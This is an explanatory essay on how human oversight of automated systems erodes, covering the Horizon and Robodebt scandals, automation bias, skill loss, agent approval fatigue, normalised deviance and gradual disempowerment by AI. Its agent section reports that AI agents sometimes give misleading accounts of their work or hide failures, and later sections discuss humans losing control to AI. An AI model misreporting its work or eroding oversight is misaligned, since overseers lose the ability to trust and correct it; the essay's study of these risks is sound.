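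Insiders can know about a system's faults before the people it harms do. Fujitsu employees knew about Horizon's bugs before any subpostmaster used it, and government lawyers objected to Robodebt's averaging before the first letter went out. The people harmed were the first to complain about Horizon and the first to make Robodebt's errors public, and they added evidence of how much harm the faults did in practice. Volunteers began to collect such evidence about Robodebt on a website, #NotMyDebt, in early 2017. The departments had far better records of who had disputed a debt and why, but they had promised savings that depended on the debts being real.

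### What complaints can measure

Organisations already record complaints and appeals, so counting them takes little work, but a rise in complaints can have many causes. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 wrong decisions a month and 3 per cent of the people affected complain, which produces 30 complaints. If newspapers then cover the problem and the share who complain rises to 12 per cent, the agency receives 120 complaints, although its work is no worse. If the agency also halves its errors in that time, it still receives 60, twice as many as before the coverage, so its work appears to have got worse.

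A low number of complaints is just as hard to interpret, because people complain only if they know about the error, think they can prove it, and have the time or help to try. Many people who received Robodebt letters assumed the government's figures were right and paid. A subpostmaster whose screen showed a balanced account during the 2010 mismatch had no reason to call anyone.

The share of appeals that succeed is a better measure of error than the number of appeals, because publicity can prompt more appeals but does not make them valid. The share still overstates the error rate if only people with strong cases appeal, and understates it if publicity brings in many weak cases. To learn its error rate, an agency has to re-examine a random sample of its decisions, including those nobody contested.

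Complaints are more useful for showing what kind of error to look for. An investigator can see that several subpostmasters described the same double entry without knowing how many had unexplained shortfalls. Ten such descriptions are enough to justify searching the error logs, regardless of press coverage. But someone has to record the details of each complaint so that they can be compared, and "user error" is a poor category for this.

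In January 2017, early in the Robodebt scheme, the department said that about one in five people who received a first letter turned out to owe nothing once they had explained the difference. Officials treated this as proof that the process worked, because those people had got the chance to explain. They could equally have asked how many of the people who had not replied also owed nothing.

Tribunal rulings should have been a stronger signal, because an independent person had examined the facts. But the tribunal did not generally publish decisions at the first level, where Carney sat. The department accepted its defeats there instead of appealing to the next level, which could have led to a published ruling. Each successful appellant got a new calculation, and the next person had to start the argument again. Two simple repairs would be to publish all such rulings, with names removed, and to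 require a department to explain why it keeps using a method that it has repeatedly failed to defend.

### Near misses and duties to report

Aviation has long had a system for collecting warnings from many organisations. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner on its way to Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

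The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, was partly a response to this accident. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes names before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reported them within ten days. The system's managers caution that its numbers do not measure how often something happens, because reporting is voluntary. They use the reports to find hazards, which is also the best use of complaints.

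Subpostmasters, by contrast, reported to the organisation that could sue and prosecute them, and an honest report of a shortfall was evidence against them. An independent office that accepted reports without treating them as admissions might have recognised the pattern within a few years, though it would have needed access to Fujitsu's error logs to confirm it. For Robodebt, the obvious reporters were compliance officers like Taylor, who saw many cases and understood the method. But near misses are harder to recognise in such work than in aviation, because a clerk who sends out a false debt may never hear of it again, while a pilot who flies too close to a mountain knows it afterwards.

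The legal duties to report AI incidents that exist in 2026 would cover few such failures. A Californian law in force since January requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It covers dangers such as stolen models and loss of control that lead to death or injury, so developers would not have to report a false debt.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer. Its definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and its list of high-risk uses includes software that public authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits. Providers of high-risk systems must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or sooner in the most serious cases. However, the Act's postponement to December 2027 covers many of these systems. The Act also excludes programs that only carry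 out rules written by people, so it would probably not cover Robodebt's division by 26 or Horizon's bookkeeping.

Even when the Act covers a system, the provider has to report harm only if it finds a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The Post Office and Fujitsu spent years denying such a link. However, the Act allows anyone who suspects a breach to complain directly to a supervisory authority, which could then compare complaints from people who don't know of one another.

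## Why do people lose the ability to oversee a system that works well?

The Post Office and the Australian government had reasons to disbelieve people who complained about their systems. Oversight can also weaken in an organisation that wants to hear about faults, because people get little practice in dealing with failure when a system rarely fails. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of this problem in industrial plants and aircraft.

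### The rarest and hardest jobs

Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to people. In an automated plant, operators watch the controls and take over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that good automation makes both jobs harder.

An experienced operator can bring a chemical process smoothly to a new temperature with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes the temperature swing back and forth around the target. Such skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner. People usually take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than an ordinary day. An operator who is out of practice also can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own last clumsy adjustment.

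Operators' knowledge also fades, because people remember best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that their successors would never acquire those skills. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing at the moment. Those who controlled a process by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator summoned by an alarm has no such time, and a supervisor called in to help may be just as out of practice.

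Watching a system is no easier, as experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Plants therefore rely on alarms, but somebody has to notice when an alarm has stopped working, and nobody at Starling did for years. Managers can make operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller may also compensate for a growing fault, so that the readings look normal until the fault is too large for it to correct.

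Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies as well as set responses. The systems that least often need human intervention may therefore need the most spending on training, which is hard to justify when there were few faults in the last year.

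The paper draws on earlier studies and contains no new experiment, but its argument has lasted. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of three fields, concluded that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

### Bias, complacency and lost skill

Suppose a bank's screening software rates a match between a customer and a sanctioned person as probably false. An analyst who closes the alert even though the dates of birth agree shows automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's advice against other evidence. The term also covers missing a problem because the system gave no warning. An analyst who no longer opens the customer's documents shows complacency, or checking less than the risk warrants. An analyst who opens them but has forgotten how to compare two spellings of an Arabic name has lost a skill.

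All three analysts close the same alert, so a manager who looks only at the result cannot tell them apart, but their problems need different remedies. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) is the standard review of the first two problems. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency arises when people are doing several tasks at once and the automated task competes for attention with the manual ones. Some of this is sensible. An analyst with forty other alerts has good reason to spend less time on one that the software rates as harmless, but it is hard to know how much less.

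Both experts and beginners became complacent, and practice alone did not fix this. Training helped when it exposed people to failures of the automated aid they were learning to use. They later checked its advice more thoroughly, though not always thoroughly enough. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, however, neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. A second reviewer who sees the same recommendation may therefore add less protection than a bank expects.

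Practice will do little for an analyst who can still read the documents but doesn't open them, though it is the obvious remedy for a lost skill.

### Accountants who had forgotten depreciation

A company that buys a machine for €100,000 might spread the cost evenly over ten years in its accounts, while the tax rules let it deduct 25 per cent of the remaining value each year. After two years it has written off €20,000 in its accounts and €43,750 for tax. Somebody has to track the difference for every machine, and a mistake that has built up over several years is hard to trace.

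Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied an accounting firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees, where a program had done this work for seven years. The firm then replaced the program with a less automated one to simplify its computer systems. Experienced accountants found they had forgotten how to do the work. One, who had worked there for 15 years, described feeling unsure how to do the task. The accountants had to relearn it on the job, and Digital Nation's *AI and skillsets* reports that the firm's clients had major problems in the meantime.

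The researchers had come to ask about automation in general and learned of the lost skills from a passing remark, according to Aalto University's *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating*. Between 2016 and 2020, they held 25 interviews with 16 people, including two from the company that made the program.

They explain the loss as a loop. As the accountants relied more on the program, they became complacent, paid less attention to what it was doing, stopped maintaining their own skills and checked its results less closely. This made them less able to work without it, so they relied on it more. One accountant said that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things". The program kept producing reports, so neither the accountants nor their managers had to face the loss. In an earlier paper on the same firm, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen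 and colleagues (2018) call this loss "latent deskilling".

A team can also lose a skill without anyone forgetting it. Two of the accountants who had some of these duties had joined the firm only one or two years before the first interviews, and they may never have learned the manual method. If the older staff had left, nobody at the firm would have remembered it.

The study covers one firm and relies on people's memories. Nobody tested the accountants before the program arrived or while it was running, so the size of the loss is unknown. The case also cannot show how common such losses are, because firms rarely let researchers see them, and losses that cause a disruption are more likely to become known. It is better evidence that a loss can go unnoticed, because the managers who removed the program would presumably have arranged training first if they had known about the loss.

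### Four Polish endoscopy centres

Unlike the accounting case, a study of colonoscopy in Poland has before-and-after figures. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

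At the end of 2021, four centres taking part in a trial introduced software that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen during a colonoscopy. The software was on some days and off on others, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared those examinations with ones from the three months before the software arrived. The comparison left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software was introduced, while the doctors were getting used to it.

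| | Examinations | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unassisted rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). There was still a fall after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience.

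The study's main weakness is that it had no centres without AI to compare over the same months, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have hurried, but the study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel.

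The bottom row of the table adds to this doubt. With the software on, doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it in the autumn, although this difference could be chance. Both rates could have been lowered by haste, a change in the patients, or a general drop in attention that the software only partly made up for. Chance probably also affected the results for individual centres. The rate at the centre that started highest, at 39.7 per cent, fell by 12.1 percentage points, and an unusually high figure tends to be followed by a lower one.

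Even if AI caused the whole fall, the problem may be closer to complacency than to "deskilling". Each doctor did an average of only 39 of the counted examinations with the software on, which seems too few to make anyone forget a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without AI. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when the software was on. Doctors who get used to waiting for a marker might keep doing so when the software is off. That habit might wear off quickly.

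It is also uncertain how much the missed growths mattered. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at almost the same rate in both periods, about six per 100 unassisted examinations, but they found too few to rule out a difference.

The journal printed several replies in December 2025. One letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), has the same title as the study and interprets the fall as "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise one part of a task less and turn their attention to others. In another, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry more about trainees, who might never learn to search the bowel properly, and recommend regular sessions with the software off. In their reply, the researchers who ran the study call their work hypothesis-generating and say good clinical trials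 are needed to find out whether the effect is genuine. Their original paper had suggested randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work under both conditions in a random order.

### Approving an agent's work

An AI agent is a program built around a language model. It plans a step, carries it out with tools such as a code editor, checks the result and repeats. A person who supervises an agent has too much to look at, unlike Bainbridge's operators, who had too little. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), lists as one danger of interacting agents that people's capacity to oversee them runs out before anyone can intervene.

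*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes what a conscientious user of an agent would have to follow: its written reasoning, the tools it chooses, the data it passes to them, its changes of plan and everything it produces. Agents generate this faster than people can read it. Many agents also stop to ask for permission, and users who get these requests all day stop paying attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue.

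In a hypothetical case, an agent asks for approval 200 times a day. Reviewing the requests takes six hours and 40 minutes if the user spends two minutes on each, but about 17 minutes at five seconds each. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a user who approves everything will let one through about every five working days, may not notice it even then, and will have learned from experience that approving is safe.

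People look for shortcuts under such conditions. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both assumptions usually hold, which makes them hard to give up. But agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their work or hide that they have failed at a task.

The paper's central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer": long use of AI weakens the attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the task that overseers need. An agent's overseer is usually also its user, so the two roles can't be kept apart. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop, in which developers use people's approvals to train later versions of an agent. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favour agents that produce such text, and users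 will then examine it even less.

This is a position paper, and its evidence comes from other people's research, including programmers' descriptions of their boredom and an early study of brain activity during essay writing. Much of that evidence concerns people who use AI to do a task, and reviewing an AI's work may affect people differently. A reviewer who regularly finds mistakes gets practice and feedback. Bainbridge made a similar point about plants with frequent alarms, where operators get plenty of experience during normal work. The claim is therefore most convincing for agents so reliable that their users rarely find mistakes. The claim also combines fatigue with loss of skill, even though a night's sleep may be enough to recover from fatigue and lost skill takes longer to regain.

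Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. This is a good answer for payments and file deletions, but less so for a draft that the user can still throw away. They also question whether better explanations will solve the problem, since people have to read explanations too, and a wrong one can mislead them.

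Their own proposals include asking users to record a view before seeing the agent's recommendation, grouping related actions so that users can review them together, and having software do any checks that need no judgement. They also recommend breaks and regular work without AI. Some of these measures reduce the number of decisions, but others add work, and the paper acknowledges that users may not like systems designed to stop them from relying on AI too much.

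### When does a lost skill matter?

People have given up many skills without much harm. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues mention handwriting, which typing replaced, and changing gears by hand. Keeping up an obsolete skill takes time that people could use to learn something else.

Automation can also free attention for harder problems. Bainbridge describes experiments in which people handled a single control task better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another study, pilots with an autopilot planned further ahead when the emergency was in the aircraft itself, but planned less when the problem was outside it. Van de Sande and colleagues expect a similar benefit in colonoscopy. If software watches for growths, doctors might inspect more of the bowel wall and think harder about which growths matter. The Polish figures offer little support for this, because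 the detection rate with the software was no higher than the earlier rate without it. However, a detection rate doesn't measure whether doctors made better decisions about treatment.

Whether AI assistance is worth the loss of skill depends on how good the assisted work is. Suppose AI is available for 95 of every 100 colonoscopies and doctors' detection rate falls by 6 percentage points in the other five. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points. With that gain, doctors would find adenomas in about seven more patients per 100 than before AI. But the doctors in such trials may already have become worse at working without AI. If that had lowered their unassisted rate by 6 points, the real gain from AI would be only 2.1 points, and the benefit would shrink to fewer than two patients per 100. With the rates from the four Polish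 centres, doctors would find adenomas in about three fewer patients per 100 than before AI. An organisation cannot tell whether it has gained or lost overall unless it measured how well people worked before it introduced the software.

Averages also leave out the cases when the software is wrong. Gaube and colleagues distinguish overseers who take over from a failed system from those who detect its errors. Someone who takes over must be able to do the task, but a passenger can tell that a taxi is going the wrong way without knowing how to drive. Losing the ability to do a task is therefore less serious if people can still recognise a bad result and the organisation has another fallback. It is more serious if recognising a bad result takes the same skill as doing the task, as it probably does for a doctor looking for a growth that the software has missed. Reid and colleagues note that programs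 can check much of an agent's code automatically, whereas a qualified practitioner has to assess an agent's legal work. This suggests that a law firm has more to lose than a software company if its staff get out of practice.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals record performance with and without AI as separate indicators. A fall in unassisted performance alone would not prove harm, but it would be more worrying if people also missed more of the software's mistakes, or if assisted work became no better than unassisted work used to be. Researchers could test whether the software caused the decline by introducing it at different centres in a random order and recording how long doctors spend on each examination.

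They could also take the software away again and measure how long people take to recover. If detection returned to its old level within days, people had probably just got into the habit of waiting for the marker, while a recovery that took months would suggest they had lost the skill. An organisation can compare the recovery time with how long its work can wait. An accounting firm may have weeks to relearn depreciation before the next tax deadline, but a pilot who has to take over from an autopilot may have only seconds.

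## Why does dependence grow when nobody has decided that it should?

The northern European accounting firm bought a program that worked, and over seven years its staff forgot how to calculate depreciation, although nobody had decided that they should. Organisations and industries can become dependent in the same way, through many small decisions that each made sense to the person who took them. Researchers have studied this drift since the 1980s, mostly by working backwards from accidents.

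### Rasmussen's three boundaries

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the industrial safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) describes work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. An organisation that crosses the first goes bankrupt, the second marks the most work that people can or will do, and the third marks where the work stops being safe. Inside the space, people can choose how they do their jobs, and they constantly try small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of molecules in a gas.

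Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to work, and both pressures move practice towards the safety boundary. Managers see the accounts every month and staff feel the workload every day, but usually nobody can see that boundary until someone has crossed it.

Backup defences make the loss of oversight even harder to see. If a bank has two analysts check each alert and one starts to skim, nothing goes wrong as long as the other is careful. Whether one person can safely take a shortcut therefore depends on which shortcuts others have already taken, and those people may work in another department. Rasmussen expects such defences to decay over time wherever the pressure to save money dominates.

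The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. Rasmussen traces the accident to decisions about the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers, berths and timetable. Different people made these decisions at different times, each trying to save money or time in their own area, and none could see how the decisions combined. Rasmussen argues that if someone had prevented the final mistake, another would very likely have caused the accident later.

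Rasmussen is sceptical of some common remedies because people tend to use up an extra safety margin, and a safety campaign works only while someone keeps it going against the daily pressure to economise. Rasmussen notes that "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel", and would rather make the boundary of safe operation visible and let people practise near it.

The model is closer to a metaphor than a theory, because it has no units and nobody can use it to calculate how far a bank is from the edge. It also comes largely from studying disasters, so it can't show how many organisations faced the same pressures but changed course before a disaster happened.

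### The Challenger's seals

Engineers at NASA could see the warning signs and came to accept them. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Two rubber rings were supposed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, but hot gas had escaped through it.

The designers had assumed that the gas would not damage the rings, but on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, it did. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, worked out how much damage a ring could take and still seal the joint, and concluded that the margin was comfortable. Later boosters came back with worse damage, and the engineers repeatedly widened the range they considered acceptable.

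In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to expect something that once alarmed them because nothing terrible has followed. She found that the managers had mostly followed the rules. They had recorded the damage to the space shuttle's O-rings and discussed it in formal reviews, which accepted it as a known risk. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, objected that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. He argued that the erosion showed something was wrong with the joint, so nobody could use the amount of erosion to calculate a safety margin.

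On the evening before Challenger's launch, with very cold weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature of any earlier flight. NASA's managers questioned the evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The evidence looked weak partly because the discussion focused on flights with damaged O-rings, some of which had launched in warm weather. When the commission investigating the accident included flights without damage, it found that O-rings had been damaged on all four launches at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of about twenty warmer ones. Anyone looking for signs of weakening oversight needs to make the same comparison, which requires records of days when nothing went wrong.

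Accepting an anomaly is often reasonable. The shuttle had so many that NASA could not have flown if each had grounded the fleet. But an organisation can write down in advance what it would count as a fault, and make someone justify any later change to that limit. At Citigroup, staff raised the threshold for suspending sales, and nobody had to justify the change.

### Are some accidents unavoidable?

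Charles Perrow, who coined the term "normal accidents", was more pessimistic. In his 1984 book of that name, he blamed such accidents on the combination of complexity, which produces interactions that nobody foresaw, and tight coupling, which leaves little slack between steps.

Perrow's main example was the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. A valve had stuck open and was letting out cooling water. A light in the control room seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Misled by this and other readings, the operators cut back the emergency cooling.

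Perrow thought good management could not solve the problem, because the two properties call for opposite kinds of organisation. People on the spot need to improvise when surprises occur, but tight coupling requires them to follow a central plan immediately. Extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding more parts that interact.

Researchers at Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied by studying organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, such as American aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that a carrier's crew could do what Perrow thought impossible. The crew followed the chain of command on quiet days, but during busy flight operations authority moved to whoever knew most about the problem, and even the most junior sailor on deck could stop a landing. The psychologist Karl Weick tells of a seaman who reported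 losing a tool on the deck. Aircraft in the air had to land elsewhere while the crew searched for it. The next day the commander honoured the seaman in a ceremony, whereas the British Post Office told subpostmasters who reported shortfalls that they owed the money.

These studies show that such organisations exist, but not that others can easily copy them. Carriers train constantly, and navies don't have to compete on price. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested the two views on the American command of nuclear weapons, which had an apparently excellent record. He described a string of alarming near misses and mostly sided with Perrow. But Perrow's theory is hard to refute, because no number of safe years rules out an eventual accident.

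Perrow was probably right about systems that have to be both complex and fast, but many automated systems don't have to be both. During the flash crash, the five-second pause in E-Mini trading loosened the coupling with almost no harm, and Knight Capital could have done the same by tying its router to a limit.

### How a fallback disappears

An organisation can most easily return to its old way of working just after it adopts a new program. The people who used to do the work are still there, and the instructions for doing it by hand are up to date. After a few years, some of those people have left, and their successors know only how to use the program. The rules have changed, but nobody has updated the old instructions. Other departments have also begun to use the program's output. A welfare office might base its letters, fraud checks and budget forecasts on automated assessments, and would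 have to change all of them if the assessments stopped.

Economists call this lock-in. Jedlička (2026) notes in *Why do we need social singularity?* that it often depends less on a technology's quality than on sunk costs, routines and the need for compatibility with others. American railways used more than twenty incompatible track gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped one of them become the standard. A company that later switched to another gauge could not have exchanged wagons with its neighbours.

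Yearly budgets make dependence grow faster. Suppose a fallback costs €400,000 a year, and the main system has a 10 per cent chance of failing each year. A failure costs €6 million without the fallback and €1 million with it.

| | Keep the fallback | Drop it |
|---|---|---|
| Year without a failure | €400,000 | €0 |
| Year with a failure | €1.4 million | €6 million |
| Average per year | €500,000 | €600,000 |

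Keeping the fallback is cheaper on average, but it looks like a waste of €400,000 in every year without a failure. A manager who stays for five years has a 59 per cent chance of never seeing it used.

Experience is also a poor guide to whether the fallback is worth the money. If the chance of a failure were 5 per cent a year, dropping the fallback would be cheaper, costing €300,000 on average against €450,000 for keeping it. The probability of five consecutive quiet years would then be 77 per cent, which is not very different from 59 per cent, so the manager cannot tell from such a record which situation the organisation is in.

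Now suppose the manager drops the fallback, and five years later a successor wants it back. The people who ran it have gone, and rebuilding it would cost €2 million. It would save €100,000 a year on average, so the investment would take 20 years to pay off, and the successor might sensibly leave things as they are. The organisation would then be stuck with a dependence that would have been cheaper to avoid at the start. (An organisation that could not survive a loss of €6 million should pay more for a fallback than these averages suggest.)

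### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a similar argument about whole societies. It doesn't require an AI system that seeks power, or a sudden leap in what AI can do. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People influence them partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. A government needs taxpayers, and it needs soldiers, who can refuse an order.
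3. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in most roles. Firms and states that insist on keeping people in charge lose out to those that don't.
4. As the systems come to need people less, people lose both kinds of influence.
5. Losses in one area spread to others. Companies that profit from replacing workers, for example, can spend some of the money on lobbying against rules that would protect them.
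6. People may eventually be unable to command resources or affect what happens, perhaps permanently.

Kulveit and colleagues support the fourth step with the example of states that live on oil revenue. These governments depend less on taxing their citizens, so they have less need to listen to them. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might be in the same position. If it shared this money with citizens who no longer had wages, they would be better off but would depend on the state more than it depended on them.

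Dependence can start before the technology is ready. If a firm expects AI to do a job in five years, it has little reason to train people for that job now. By the time the system arrives, there may be no one else to do the work. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment".

The argument depends mostly on the claim about competition. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, gives an economic reason to believe it. Owners employ managers to respond to unforeseen events, but a manager adds less when a machine can calculate the best decision. Owners might then hand the monitoring to machines too. Fagan says that no corporation has yet eliminated managers' discretion, because the world keeps changing in unexpected ways. Competition between armies may be harsher. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that in an arms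 race a country may seem irresponsible if it doesn't adopt the superior system, even if that system makes operations too complex for people to oversee.

Dependence can grow even while people remain involved in the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are faster, but their human members accept results that do not reflect human values, a person could be present for every important decision and still have little effect on it.

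Kulveit and colleagues describe a kind of drift that might be even harder to notice than the kind Rasmussen described. A ferry company that drifts too far eventually loses a ferry, but in this version the economy grows and people get richer while their influence shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, and how much those systems spend without supervision. They concede that there is often no outside standard to compare these figures with.

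### Would people really lose control?

One objection to *Gradual Disempowerment*, from a set of rough notes called *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is that even if wages vanished, some people would still own companies, AI could invest their money for them, and governments could tax what the AI systems earned. A few people might then have most of the power, which would be bad, but humanity as a whole would not have lost it. The notes include a guess that if AI systems are technically aligned, meaning roughly that they do what their developers intend, everyone losing power is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

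This seems right about the near future, but formal ownership doesn't always bring control. Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the King's name, and the King has almost no say in how the government spends it. But British monarchs noticed they were losing their power, because it took a civil war and a revolution, among other things, to remove it.

Jedlička also doubts that people would stay passive, as they do in scenarios where each loss of influence leads to the next. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers demanded rules on AI when they went on strike in 2023. Jedlička expects different outcomes in Europe, China and the United States rather than the same loss of influence worldwide. But the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and Jedlička also expects a bloc of people whose jobs depend on AI to defend it.

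Voting is another possible protection. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests that this may not be enough, because each time an institution bypasses people, it gets worse at exercising judgement, until voters and officials no longer have the expertise to contest a decision. The country would then have only nominal oversight, though this would not have to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that permanent disempowerment requires both that people lose their influence and have no realistic way to get it back.

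The most important objection for detection is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people will understand the problem much better once it begins, and will have powerful AI to help them. This is a good reason not to panic, but it assumes that someone will notice and be able to act. Insiders knew what was wrong with Horizon and Robodebt for years before either scandal ended.

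The idea had reached the general public by autumn 2026, and CBS News published *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* in October. Much of the debate since then has been about whether people should hand over control on purpose. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who saw no alternative to rule by a hopefully benevolent AI, and writes that many people in San Francisco consider this one of the better outcomes. Two weeks later, Axios reported on a dispute among AI leaders in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026).

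On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and praised competition for helping to prevent a concentration of power. Kulveit and colleagues see competition as the main force that removes people from decisions. Both could be right, since competition can stop any one company from dominating while pushing all of them to automate.

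Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Being Against Handoverism* that most AI companies reject a handover but have no better plan. The only less bad alternative Mowshowitz knows of is not building superintelligent AI. A deliberate handover would be a decision that people could argue about, but the process described in *Gradual Disempowerment* could continue even if every company sincerely rejected a handover.

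### Ordinary dependence

Most dependence on machines is harmless, and much of it makes people safer. Fatal airline accidents have become far rarer since the 1970s while cockpits have become more automated, although better engines and training also helped. At Citigroup, automatic limits stopped most of a mistaken order that the people watching had missed. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to AI systems that are more competent than people and share their aims. If such systems existed and people could verify their aims, insisting on human decisions would cause avoidable deaths and waste money.

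A passenger in a lift depends completely on its controls and brakes, and few passengers could repair either. Nobody needs to worry about this, because inspectors test the brakes, the lift is designed to stop when something goes wrong, anyone stuck inside notices at once, and everyone else can take the stairs.

Robodebt lacked most of these protections, and the department stood to lose its promised savings if it admitted the fault. Dependence becomes a loss of oversight in cases like this, where nobody independently checks the output or the people who could stop the system would lose too much by doing so. It also happens when restoring a fallback takes longer than the work can wait.

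These conditions can change while the machine stays the same. If a hospital moves its operating theatres to the twelfth floor, the stairs are no longer a fallback for a patient who cannot leave a bed. The lift is as reliable as before, and the people who maintain it may not know about the move.

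## How can one tell whether human reviewers are still reviewing?

Organisations that keep people in charge of automated decisions often track the override rate, which is the share of those decisions that reviewers reject or change. It is easy to collect because the software usually logs every approval and rejection. A low rate could equally mean that the system makes few mistakes or that reviewers have stopped checking its decisions, though managers are tempted to assume the system is working well.

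### Two explanations for one number

Suppose two welfare offices each make 10,000 automated decisions a month, and the reviewers in each override 50 of them. In the first office, the software is wrong in 0.5 per cent of cases and the reviewers catch every error. In the second, the software is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and the reviewers catch a tenth of the errors.

| | First office | Second office |
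|---|---|---|
| Errors by the software | 50 | 500 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 50 | 50 |
| Override rate | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Errors that take effect | 0 | 450 |
| Expected catches among 100 seeded errors | 100 | 10 |

A seeded error is a case known to be wrong that somebody inserts to see whether reviewers catch it. Somebody also has to make sure that it never takes effect. If reviewers in the second office caught ten out of 100, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their true catch rate would run from about 5 to 18 per cent. If reviewers in the first office caught all 100, the interval would run from about 96 to 100 per cent. These ranges are so far apart that even ten seeded errors would nearly always be enough to distinguish the offices.

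The second office can also estimate how often its software is wrong by dividing the override rate by the catch rate. That gives 5 per cent, with a range of 3 to 10 per cent because the catch rate is uncertain. The estimate is imprecise, but it would still alarm a manager who had assumed 0.5 per cent.

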